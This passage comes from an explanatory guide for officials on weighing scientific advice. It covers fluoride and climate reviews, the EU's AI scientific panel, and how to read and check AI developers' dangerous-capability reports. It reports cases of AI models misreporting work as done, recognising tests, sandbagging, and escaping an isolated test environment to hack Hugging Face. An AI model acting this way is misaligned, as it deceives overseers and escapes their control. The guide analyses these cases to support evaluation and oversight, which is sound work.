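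Overall the reviews seem to have worked. They removed a claim that the programme could not adequately support and left a narrower one with adequate support. But almost five years passed between the first draft and the final report, and a federal judge was waiting for it.

### From the fluoride report to a court ruling

In 2016 several campaign groups petitioned the EPA to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA refused, and they sued. Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020, paused the case until the toxicology programme had finished, and then held a second trial. In September 2024 he ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children and ordered the EPA to begin making a rule.

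The ruling went further than the report, which had reached no conclusion about 0.7 mg/L. The difference came largely from a safety margin. The EPA by default wants people's exposure to be no more than a tenth of the level known to be hazardous, because some people are more sensitive than others. Chen showed that fluoridated water would fail this test even if fluoride became hazardous only at 4 mg/L:

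4 mg/L ÷ 10 = 0.4 mg/L

Since 0.7 is more than 0.4, the margin was too small. Chen also cited an estimate that a child loses one IQ point for every 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in the mother's urine during pregnancy, according to Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits*. The National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* reports that he acknowledged he was not finding with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful. In his view, the statute required only an unreasonable risk of harm.

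A reader can accept the scientific report and still reject the ruling, or vice versa. The report estimates the effects of higher exposures, while the tenfold margin is a policy for dealing with what nobody has measured. A panel should not have to choose such a margin, and an agency that applies one should say that the choice was its own.

On 21 May 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling because both sides had asked Chen to decide the case after the first trial, and he had insisted on waiting for evidence that they had agreed not to present. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains that the appeals judges did not decide whether fluoridation is an unreasonable risk. They told Chen to rule on the evidence from the first trial and to consider whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. The decision limits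 judges, who are supposed to rule on the case the parties present, but an agency is free to look for evidence that nobody has sent it.

The plaintiffs have asked the appeals court for a rehearing. Their main argument, according to tdefender's sympathetic article *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, is that the EPA raised this procedural objection for the first time on appeal. They also say Chen was only managing the case, so that he could see evidence both sides had cited. The EPA began its own review of fluoride in January 2026, several years ahead of schedule. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025.

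### The Energy Department's climate panel

The Climate Working Group went through a much shorter process. In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five people to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had publicly criticised mainstream assessments of climate change. They started writing in early April and had until 28 May to produce a draft.

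Energy Department staff reviewed the draft, but it had no independent outside review before the department published it on 29 July. The same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which a court had upheld in 2012. The EPA cited the group's report in support of the repeal. The report argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed.

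The department then took public comments for about a month and received tens of thousands. More than 85 climate scientists submitted a joint critique of over 400 pages, which accused the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting other people's research. This was a serious technical review, but volunteers had organised it themselves. The department had not chosen them for their expertise or given them a charge.

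The National Academies initiated and paid for their own study. They announced it in August and published it in mid-September, which is unusually fast for them. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, accused the Academies of partisanship and opened an inquiry. The Academies' committee had to finish before the EPA's comment deadline, so it may have been less thorough than usual. Unlike the Climate Working Group, though, it sent its report to outside reviewers before publishing it.

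Two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. They argued that the department had chosen a one-sided group and let it work in secret. Wright dissolved the group in early September, before it had answered the public comments, and the government argued that this left the court with nothing to decide. It also argued that the law did not apply because the members were only exchanging facts and information with officials. In January 2026 Judge William Young rejected both arguments and ruled that the department had broken the law.

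In his defence, Wright said that he had chosen the five for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. The authors presented the report as a draft for debate and acknowledged that their short deadline had kept them from covering every topic. Their supporters add that earlier climate assessments paid too little attention to uncertainty and to dissenting scientists, and that a group of dissenters would correct this imbalance.

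An agency can learn a lot by asking capable critics to attack the accepted view, as long as it treats the result as one side of an argument. An official could have given the group's draft to a balanced panel and asked which of the draft's criticisms were sound. The EPA cited the draft in a proposed rule before anyone had done that.

When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it was not relying on the group's report. It based the rule mainly on a legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. States and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in court.

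In the US fluoride case, the reviewers' objections changed the conclusion, but the review took so long that the report had little influence on the agency it might have helped. The US climate group finished in time for the EPA's proposal, but it skipped steps, which gave opponents grounds for a lawsuit and an easy criticism. A panel set up in advance could avoid some of the delay without skipping the checks.

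### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU now has a standing panel of this kind for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as how to test models and which models pose systemic risks. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

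Members serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or a country. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations and members' CVs.

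These rules are strict about current jobs but leave more room for judgement elsewhere. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists as members Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with a history like this would remove many of the people who have examined the most capable models. It makes more sense to keep them on the panel but off any task involving a company that has paid them or their employer.

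The panel is also supposed to have one to three members from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that very small countries could all supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted members who had uncovered the abilities and risks of models while working outside the companies that developed them. The Commission seems to have at least partly achieved both national coverage and this kind of expertise. Every EU country has a member, and the panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and several people from organisations that test models.

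### What a "qualified alert" does

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions when its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The panel needs only a reason for suspicion, so it does not have to wait for a finished study.

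An alert must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. A simple majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 votes when the panel is full. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its investigative powers or close the matter. It can ask for more information first, and the alert is not complete until the panel has supplied it.

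The panel can also ask for a company's documents while it prepares an alert. The member leading the work, the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the company supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task (normally two) can see them. The other 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence for it. Tight limits on access are sensible for trade secrets and information about weapons, but where they apply, the members who have read the documents should each write down their view, including any disagreement, before the vote.

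The regulation does not require either this or a written record of dissent, although the panel can add both to its own rules of procedure. Nor does it require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert, even though the office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. They have to write these alerts in their spare time, although independence matters most when the office did not ask for an alert and may not want it.

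The Commission had not reported any alert by 25 November 2026, but the panel had started to influence investigations less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result.

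## Read a developer's report on dangerous capabilities

A developer's report may be hundreds of pages long, with perhaps twenty about the risk in question. Those pages are easiest to read in the order of the argument. The company describes a threat and the capability that would make it worse, then chooses a test as a proxy for that capability. It tries to get the model's best performance on the test, compares the score with what people or other tools achieve, and infers a level of risk from the result.

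Suppose a company worries that its model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. It gives the model multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments. The model scores 40%, virologists score 60%, and the company concludes that the risk is low. The conclusion could be wrong if the model would have scored 65% with a search tool, or if novices mostly need help that the questions don't cover, and nobody could detect either problem from the score.

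### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

The most detailed guide to what belongs in such a report is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

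- Threat relevance: who might misuse the model and how, what the test measures, which scores would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
- Test construction and grading: the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact version tested, the safeguards that were switched on, and the methods used to bring out the model's best performance.
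- Performance: average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: who the human participants were, what time and tools they had, and how they scored, or else why there is no human comparison.
- Interpretation: the conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, how the model might soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed.

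A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for pointing to an earlier paper. The company can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

STREAM measures only disclosure. A company could meet all 28 criteria by honestly describing a terrible test, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. But the disclosure would let an official see that the test was terrible.

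Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet for every test in all three reports, including those calling for an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have disproved the company's conclusion.

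These scores involve some judgement, though two analysts scored most tests separately and the companies could object before publication. The reports also predate the standard. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares companies' disclosures on some of the same points, including elicitation, human baselines and whether the company tested the version it released.

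### The threat and the test that stands in for it

"Biological risk" is too vague to test unless the report names who might cause harm, what they would try to make, and what they would need from the model. STREAM gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a known pathogen. A state laboratory designing a new one would need very different help. If a company never says whom it is worried about, a reader cannot tell whether its test was too easy or too hard.

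No company can ask a novice to build a real weapon, so every test is a proxy, an imperfect substitute for measuring the capability itself. Many proxies give much stronger evidence for one conclusion, that a model has the capability or that it lacks it, than for the other. A model that fails multiple-choice questions that science students pass is unlikely to guide anyone through harder laboratory work. Passing them shows much less, because the options offer clues and the questions leave out the manual skill, the materials and the many chances to go wrong. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test on which students score 60%. They treat a lower score by the model as strong evidence that it lacks the capability, and a higher score as a reason for more testing.

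Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model it calls Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, depending on the safeguards, describes a high score that did not establish the capability. Anthropic had used a set of automated tasks to rule out the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. The new model beat the highest human thresholds on all but one task, so the company could no longer use them for this. It then relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 16 cases in which the model had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, along with other mistakes that a competent colleague would avoid. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

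A model's score can depend as much on the answer format as on the subject. When OpenAI tested o3 on questions about virology experiments, the model had to pick the single correct answer and scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% on this harder version. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. An official who doesn't know the answer format should not compare scores between reports.

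Omitting example questions causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for textbook facts or a workable plan.

### How hard the company tried

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A low score supports a claim of safety only if that effort was at least as good as a likely attacker's. For example, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them all. Someone who later finds a way around the refusals will get those answers.

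Companies therefore often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests and test the resulting "helpful-only" version. But removing that training can make the model worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. Testing both versions guards against either problem.

Results also depend on whether the model could search the web, how long it could work, how many attempts it had, and whether the company counted the average score or the best. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an average speedup of 33 times, compared with 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, but its strongest attempts came close to its predecessor's.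 An official who saw only the averages might have thought the ability had declined. With a dangerous capability, a single good attempt may be enough to cause harm, so the best score deserves attention as well as the average.

If a report gives a low score but doesn't describe how testers tried to elicit the model's best performance, readers should treat the score as a minimum. It doesn't show how much better the model would do for someone more determined.

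### Models that recognise tests

A model may also do badly because it has worked out it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 noticed a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its private reasoning, it called the situation a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be.

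Anthropic looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, using two methods of reading its internal activity and also asking it how likely each conversation was to be a test. All three methods showed high rates of awareness, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations the model had recognised as tests. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to behaving differently under observation, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved somewhat more. Suppressing two related signals had smaller or less consistent effects.

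The main worry in tests of dangerous capabilities is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to avoid new restrictions. Anthropic had another model look for signs of this in 2,440 test transcripts, and a researcher read the nine it flagged. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to make a real attempt. In two, it indicated that it would not try its hardest on the most harmful part of the task. In the last, the model declined to cheat on a speed test.

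Anthropic judged that this probably had little effect on its conclusions, which seems reasonable for the cases it found. But it also notes that none of the tests in this sample were critical to its main risk decisions, so the check covered the less important evidence. The check also could not catch a model that held back without writing anything suspicious. Recognising a test does not always lower the score. In one transcript, part of the model's justification for helping was that the request looked like an evaluation.

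If a report on a recent model includes no check of this kind, its low scores deserve less weight.

### What the score is compared with

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better, but they couldn't tell whether its scores were high by any other standard. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three. One comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

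Comparing a model only with its predecessors can also mislead, because each release can look like a small step from the last even as the series surpasses expert level.

Human scores also need scrutiny, because experts who are unpaid, rushed or working outside their speciality are likely to do badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A report should therefore state how many people took part, how the company recruited them, how much time they had, and whether they could use the internet. If it states only that the model "outperformed experts", the reader cannot judge whether the comparison was fair.

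The most direct comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. In an uplift trial, researchers assign some participants to use the model and others to work without it, usually with ordinary internet access, and then compare the results. Without the second group, researchers can't tell how much of the first group's performance was due to the model.

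These trials are hard to run well. Participants in the internet-only group may use a chatbot at home, and search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page. In a shared laboratory, one person can contaminate equipment and spoil everyone else's samples. Participants who work for the AI company may be much better at using the model than most attackers. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed people with experience of running such trials, recommend that companies disclose how they recruited and trained participants and what they did to stop people breaking the rules.

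### How much a small test can show

Companies often run too few attempts or recruit too few people to support a reassuring conclusion. Two calculations show how large the problem can be.

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is:

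1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 10% after 30 attempts with no successes, and about 1% after 300. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

This matters because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, although the attacker would still need to recognise it. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is just under 10%.

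The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Running one question 30 times fits that assumption reasonably well, but the resulting bound applies only to that question. It also applies only to the elicitation the company used, so 300 attempts with a poor prompt may be less informative than 30 with a good one.

The second calculation concerns uplift trials. Suppose 20% of people can complete a task with the internet alone and 40% can do it with the model. A doubling like this would matter a great deal. Researchers usually want a trial with at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of people needed in each group is:

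[1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 82

The 0.3 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, participants who work independently, and a result that is either success or failure. It also uses an approximation that is less accurate in small trials.

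With only 20 people in each group, the power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40% is about 28%, so more than seven such trials in ten would miss it. If four of the 20 people without the model succeeded, at least ten of the 20 with it would have to succeed for the difference to be significant. If eight did, as expected, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +48. A company could then truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the model might have tripled the success rate.

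An official who reads that phrase should ask for the number of participants and the confidence interval. Trials that score people's work in detail often need fewer participants than trials that record only success or failure. If people work in teams, the number of teams matters more than the number of people.

Errors in the test itself can be larger than any of this. Anthropic found that its test of training speed had run on different processors at different times. When it reran the test on consistent hardware, the figure for Opus 4.7 rose from 35 times to 51 times. A company that publishes such a correction shows that someone was checking its results.

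### From the result to a level of risk

The last step, from test results to a conclusion about risk, is often the least explained. Critics of developer reports complain that companies list their scores and announce that the risk is acceptable without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be best placed to interpret the results, because they know both the system and the tests. But if developers don't explain their reasoning, nobody else can tell whether it was sound.

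As with a study's protocol, the company should write down beforehand which results would change its conclusion, and give that statement to someone outside the company. In STREAM's invented example, the company must raise its risk rating if three of five conditions are met. The conditions include model scores above the expert average on at least two benchmarks and an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

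The standard also covers how long the developer's staff had to consider the results before release, because in some past releases they had only days or even hours. A report that describes disagreement among the staff is more credible than one that implies they all found a difficult question easy.

### Reading Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic published its report on 9 June 2026 and has released newer models since. It is a good report to practise on because it is unusually detailed and the company found its conclusion difficult.

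Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block advanced work in biology and some other fields. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved users. The company already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applies safeguards against this. It was harder to judge whether the model could help a well-funded team make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the company's threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

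| Step | What Anthropic reports | Stated, assumed or missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A well-funded team developing a new chemical or biological weapon | Stated |
| Capability | Replacing one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit | Stated |
| Tests | Experts probing the model for harmful help, a crop-disease exercise, two uplift trials and two automated biology tasks | Stated, with the purpose of each |
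| Elicitation | A helpful-only version for most work with human participants, generally with web search and research tools | Mostly stated; that this earlier version was about as capable as the final one is assumed |
| Baseline | 57 people for one automated task; three chemists without the model for the chemical trial | Missing for the crop exercise and the biological trial |
| Result | Numbers for the automated tasks; mostly descriptions for the uplift trials | Scores and uncertainty are missing for both uplift trials |
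| Inference | The model is too weak at original ideas and strategic judgement | Reasons stated; what would have changed the conclusion is missing |

The company considers the crop-disease exercise its strongest single sign of danger. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

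Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show whether the specialists would have won without it. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. The graders also estimated the 72.5 days rather than measuring it. In this case, the missing baseline could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

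In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for either group. A trial this small can easily miss a real difference. If it had recorded only success or failure, and the true success rates were 40% with the model and 20% without it, an exact statistical test would have found a significant difference in favour of the model about one time in a hundred. The graders used a more detailed scale, which helps, but three people are still a very small comparison group. Anthropic also calls these chemists non-experts, presumably meaning they had no expertise in weapons, but a reader needs to know which kind of expertise the company meant.

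The biological trial involved five teams of three, and Anthropic describes no comparison group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

The automated tasks provide better numbers but resemble the threat less closely. In one, the model had to predict how well pieces of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, would perform an unknown function, and then design better ones. Its average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants for design and above the 90th for prediction. In the other, it outperformed a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic calls both tasks "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, meaning that a capable weapons designer would need these skills and many others.

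The company gives two main reasons for concluding that the model still falls short. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to carry out flawed plans even after identifying the flaws. These observations came from several exercises and bear directly on whether the model could replace a leading specialist.

Some of the other considerations are weaker. Anthropic discounts strong results partly because models tend to do worse in real work than on tests. It has seen this most clearly in software engineering and believes that biology is similar, but the chapter presents no biological evidence. The company also points out that users need scientific and AI expertise to get the most from the model. This is reassuring about novices but much less so about a well-funded team, which could hire experts in both fields. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test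 the model's biological designs in a laboratory, which leaves open whether they would work.

The most important omission is a rule for combining the evidence. The model passed the lower of two marks that Anthropic had set for "notable" performance on the RNA task, and the only mark for the virus-shell task. In the chapter, Anthropic doesn't explain how many marks the model would have had to pass, or how the crop exercise would have had to turn out, for the answer to change. It also doesn't say how long staff had to weigh the results or whether any of them disagreed.

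Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, and gives no probability. An official who has to compare the risk with a threshold for action will need at least a range. A fair summary would include both the headline finding that the model "does not cross the threshold" and the company's belief that, without safeguards, it can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Someone who read only the headline could think the model cannot help such actors.

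Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reached the same conclusion about new weapons "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objects that the decision depends too much on a few people's opinions. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the total number of experts may have been less than ten.

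The critique also suggests that elicitation was weak on the RNA task. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, based on a price of about $50 per million tokens (small chunks of text) and specialist pay of $150 to $250 an hour. Money is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but the June report offers some support for the suspicion. Mythos 5 improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it a longer time limit, twice as many tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts. Those eight reports may account for some of the improvement, so a run with only the extra time and tokens would be a better test.

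### Why companies leave things out

Developers withhold detail for security and commercial secrecy, which also make peer review difficult. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Safety teams often write these reports under pressure from a release date.

Security is a strong reason to withhold a test's content, but a weak reason to withhold most of the information STREAM found missing. Knowing how many people were in a comparison group or how long the model was allowed to work doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Developers can usually publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out and still show how hard the test was. Publishing one question out of a hundred also does little to spoil the test.

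Developers may keep part of their argument secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5 had not dramatically accelerated AI research partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own work. It has published some of these measures but says it cannot be fully open about them for competitive reasons, so the public cannot fully check its reasoning on this point.

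An agency can deal with most of these objections by asking the company to publish some details and share others in confidence. The company can nearly always publish sample sizes, confidence intervals, time limits, elicitation budgets and the results that would have changed its conclusion. It can confidentially show the agency the questions, the model's answers and its internal measures. If it refuses both requests, the agency should treat the conclusion as the company's opinion and look for evidence elsewhere.

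## Check the developer's report

To check a developer's report, an official needs access to something the company controls, such as its transcripts, its staff or the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The comparison overstates the scrutiny of food, since a US manufacturer can decide that its own ingredient is safe without telling the FDA. But the main complaint is fair, especially in the United States, where outsiders' access mostly depends on the company's consent.

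### What governments can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime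 unsupervised, or escaping control.

A model can also be dangerous before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. Even on the three-month schedule, the state might not hear about a model like Mythos Preview until after the announcement.

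New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of SB 53 but gives officials a little more control. An office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could probably use that power to ask for sample sizes or time limits. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the office has opened registration for developers.

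Neither state law expressly lets officials test a model or demand raw results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law's text supports the first part of that description better than the second. To get evidence beyond the required reports and tips from employees, officials depend on the company's cooperation or on broader investigative powers, such as an attorney general's subpoena.

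The EU's powers are much stronger. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to send the office their safety frameworks. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed but still has to comply with the Act.

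Using these powers takes staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent developers its first formal questions in late August. It titled them "simple" requests, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for the AI systems the office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the office can fine it for a misleading reply. A binding request is safer when the evidence could change a decision.

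| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| On release | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Code signatories send the AI Office a report on the model |
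| On internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary to the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Code signatories cover internal use in their risk management and reporting |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
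| False statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to demand data or test the model | None stated | None stated, but the office can add reporting duties | Both |

The fines differ greatly for a large company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. Both state laws also exempt a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a claim like "our tests suggest the risk is low" would be hard to punish even if it turned out to be badly wrong.

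In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for similar conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

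California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he relied on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and called the company's conduct a public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal documents that SB 53 did not expressly entitle it to see.

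Some states are also turning to independent auditors. Illinois will require large developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls this the first such mandate in the country. The state will get the full reports and the public will see redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom then asked for advice on placing auditors inside AI companies and on extending incident reports to cover loss of control.

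### Six ways to check a report

Suppose a company reports that its model tried a hacking task 30 times and failed every time, and concludes that the model lacks the ability. An official could check this in several ways, listed here from the one that requires the least access to the one that requires the most.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report for consistency | Contradictions, missing tests, the wrong model version | Anything absent from all the company's documents |
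| Question the staff | Abandoned tests, disagreements, rushed decisions | Mistakes the staff have not noticed |
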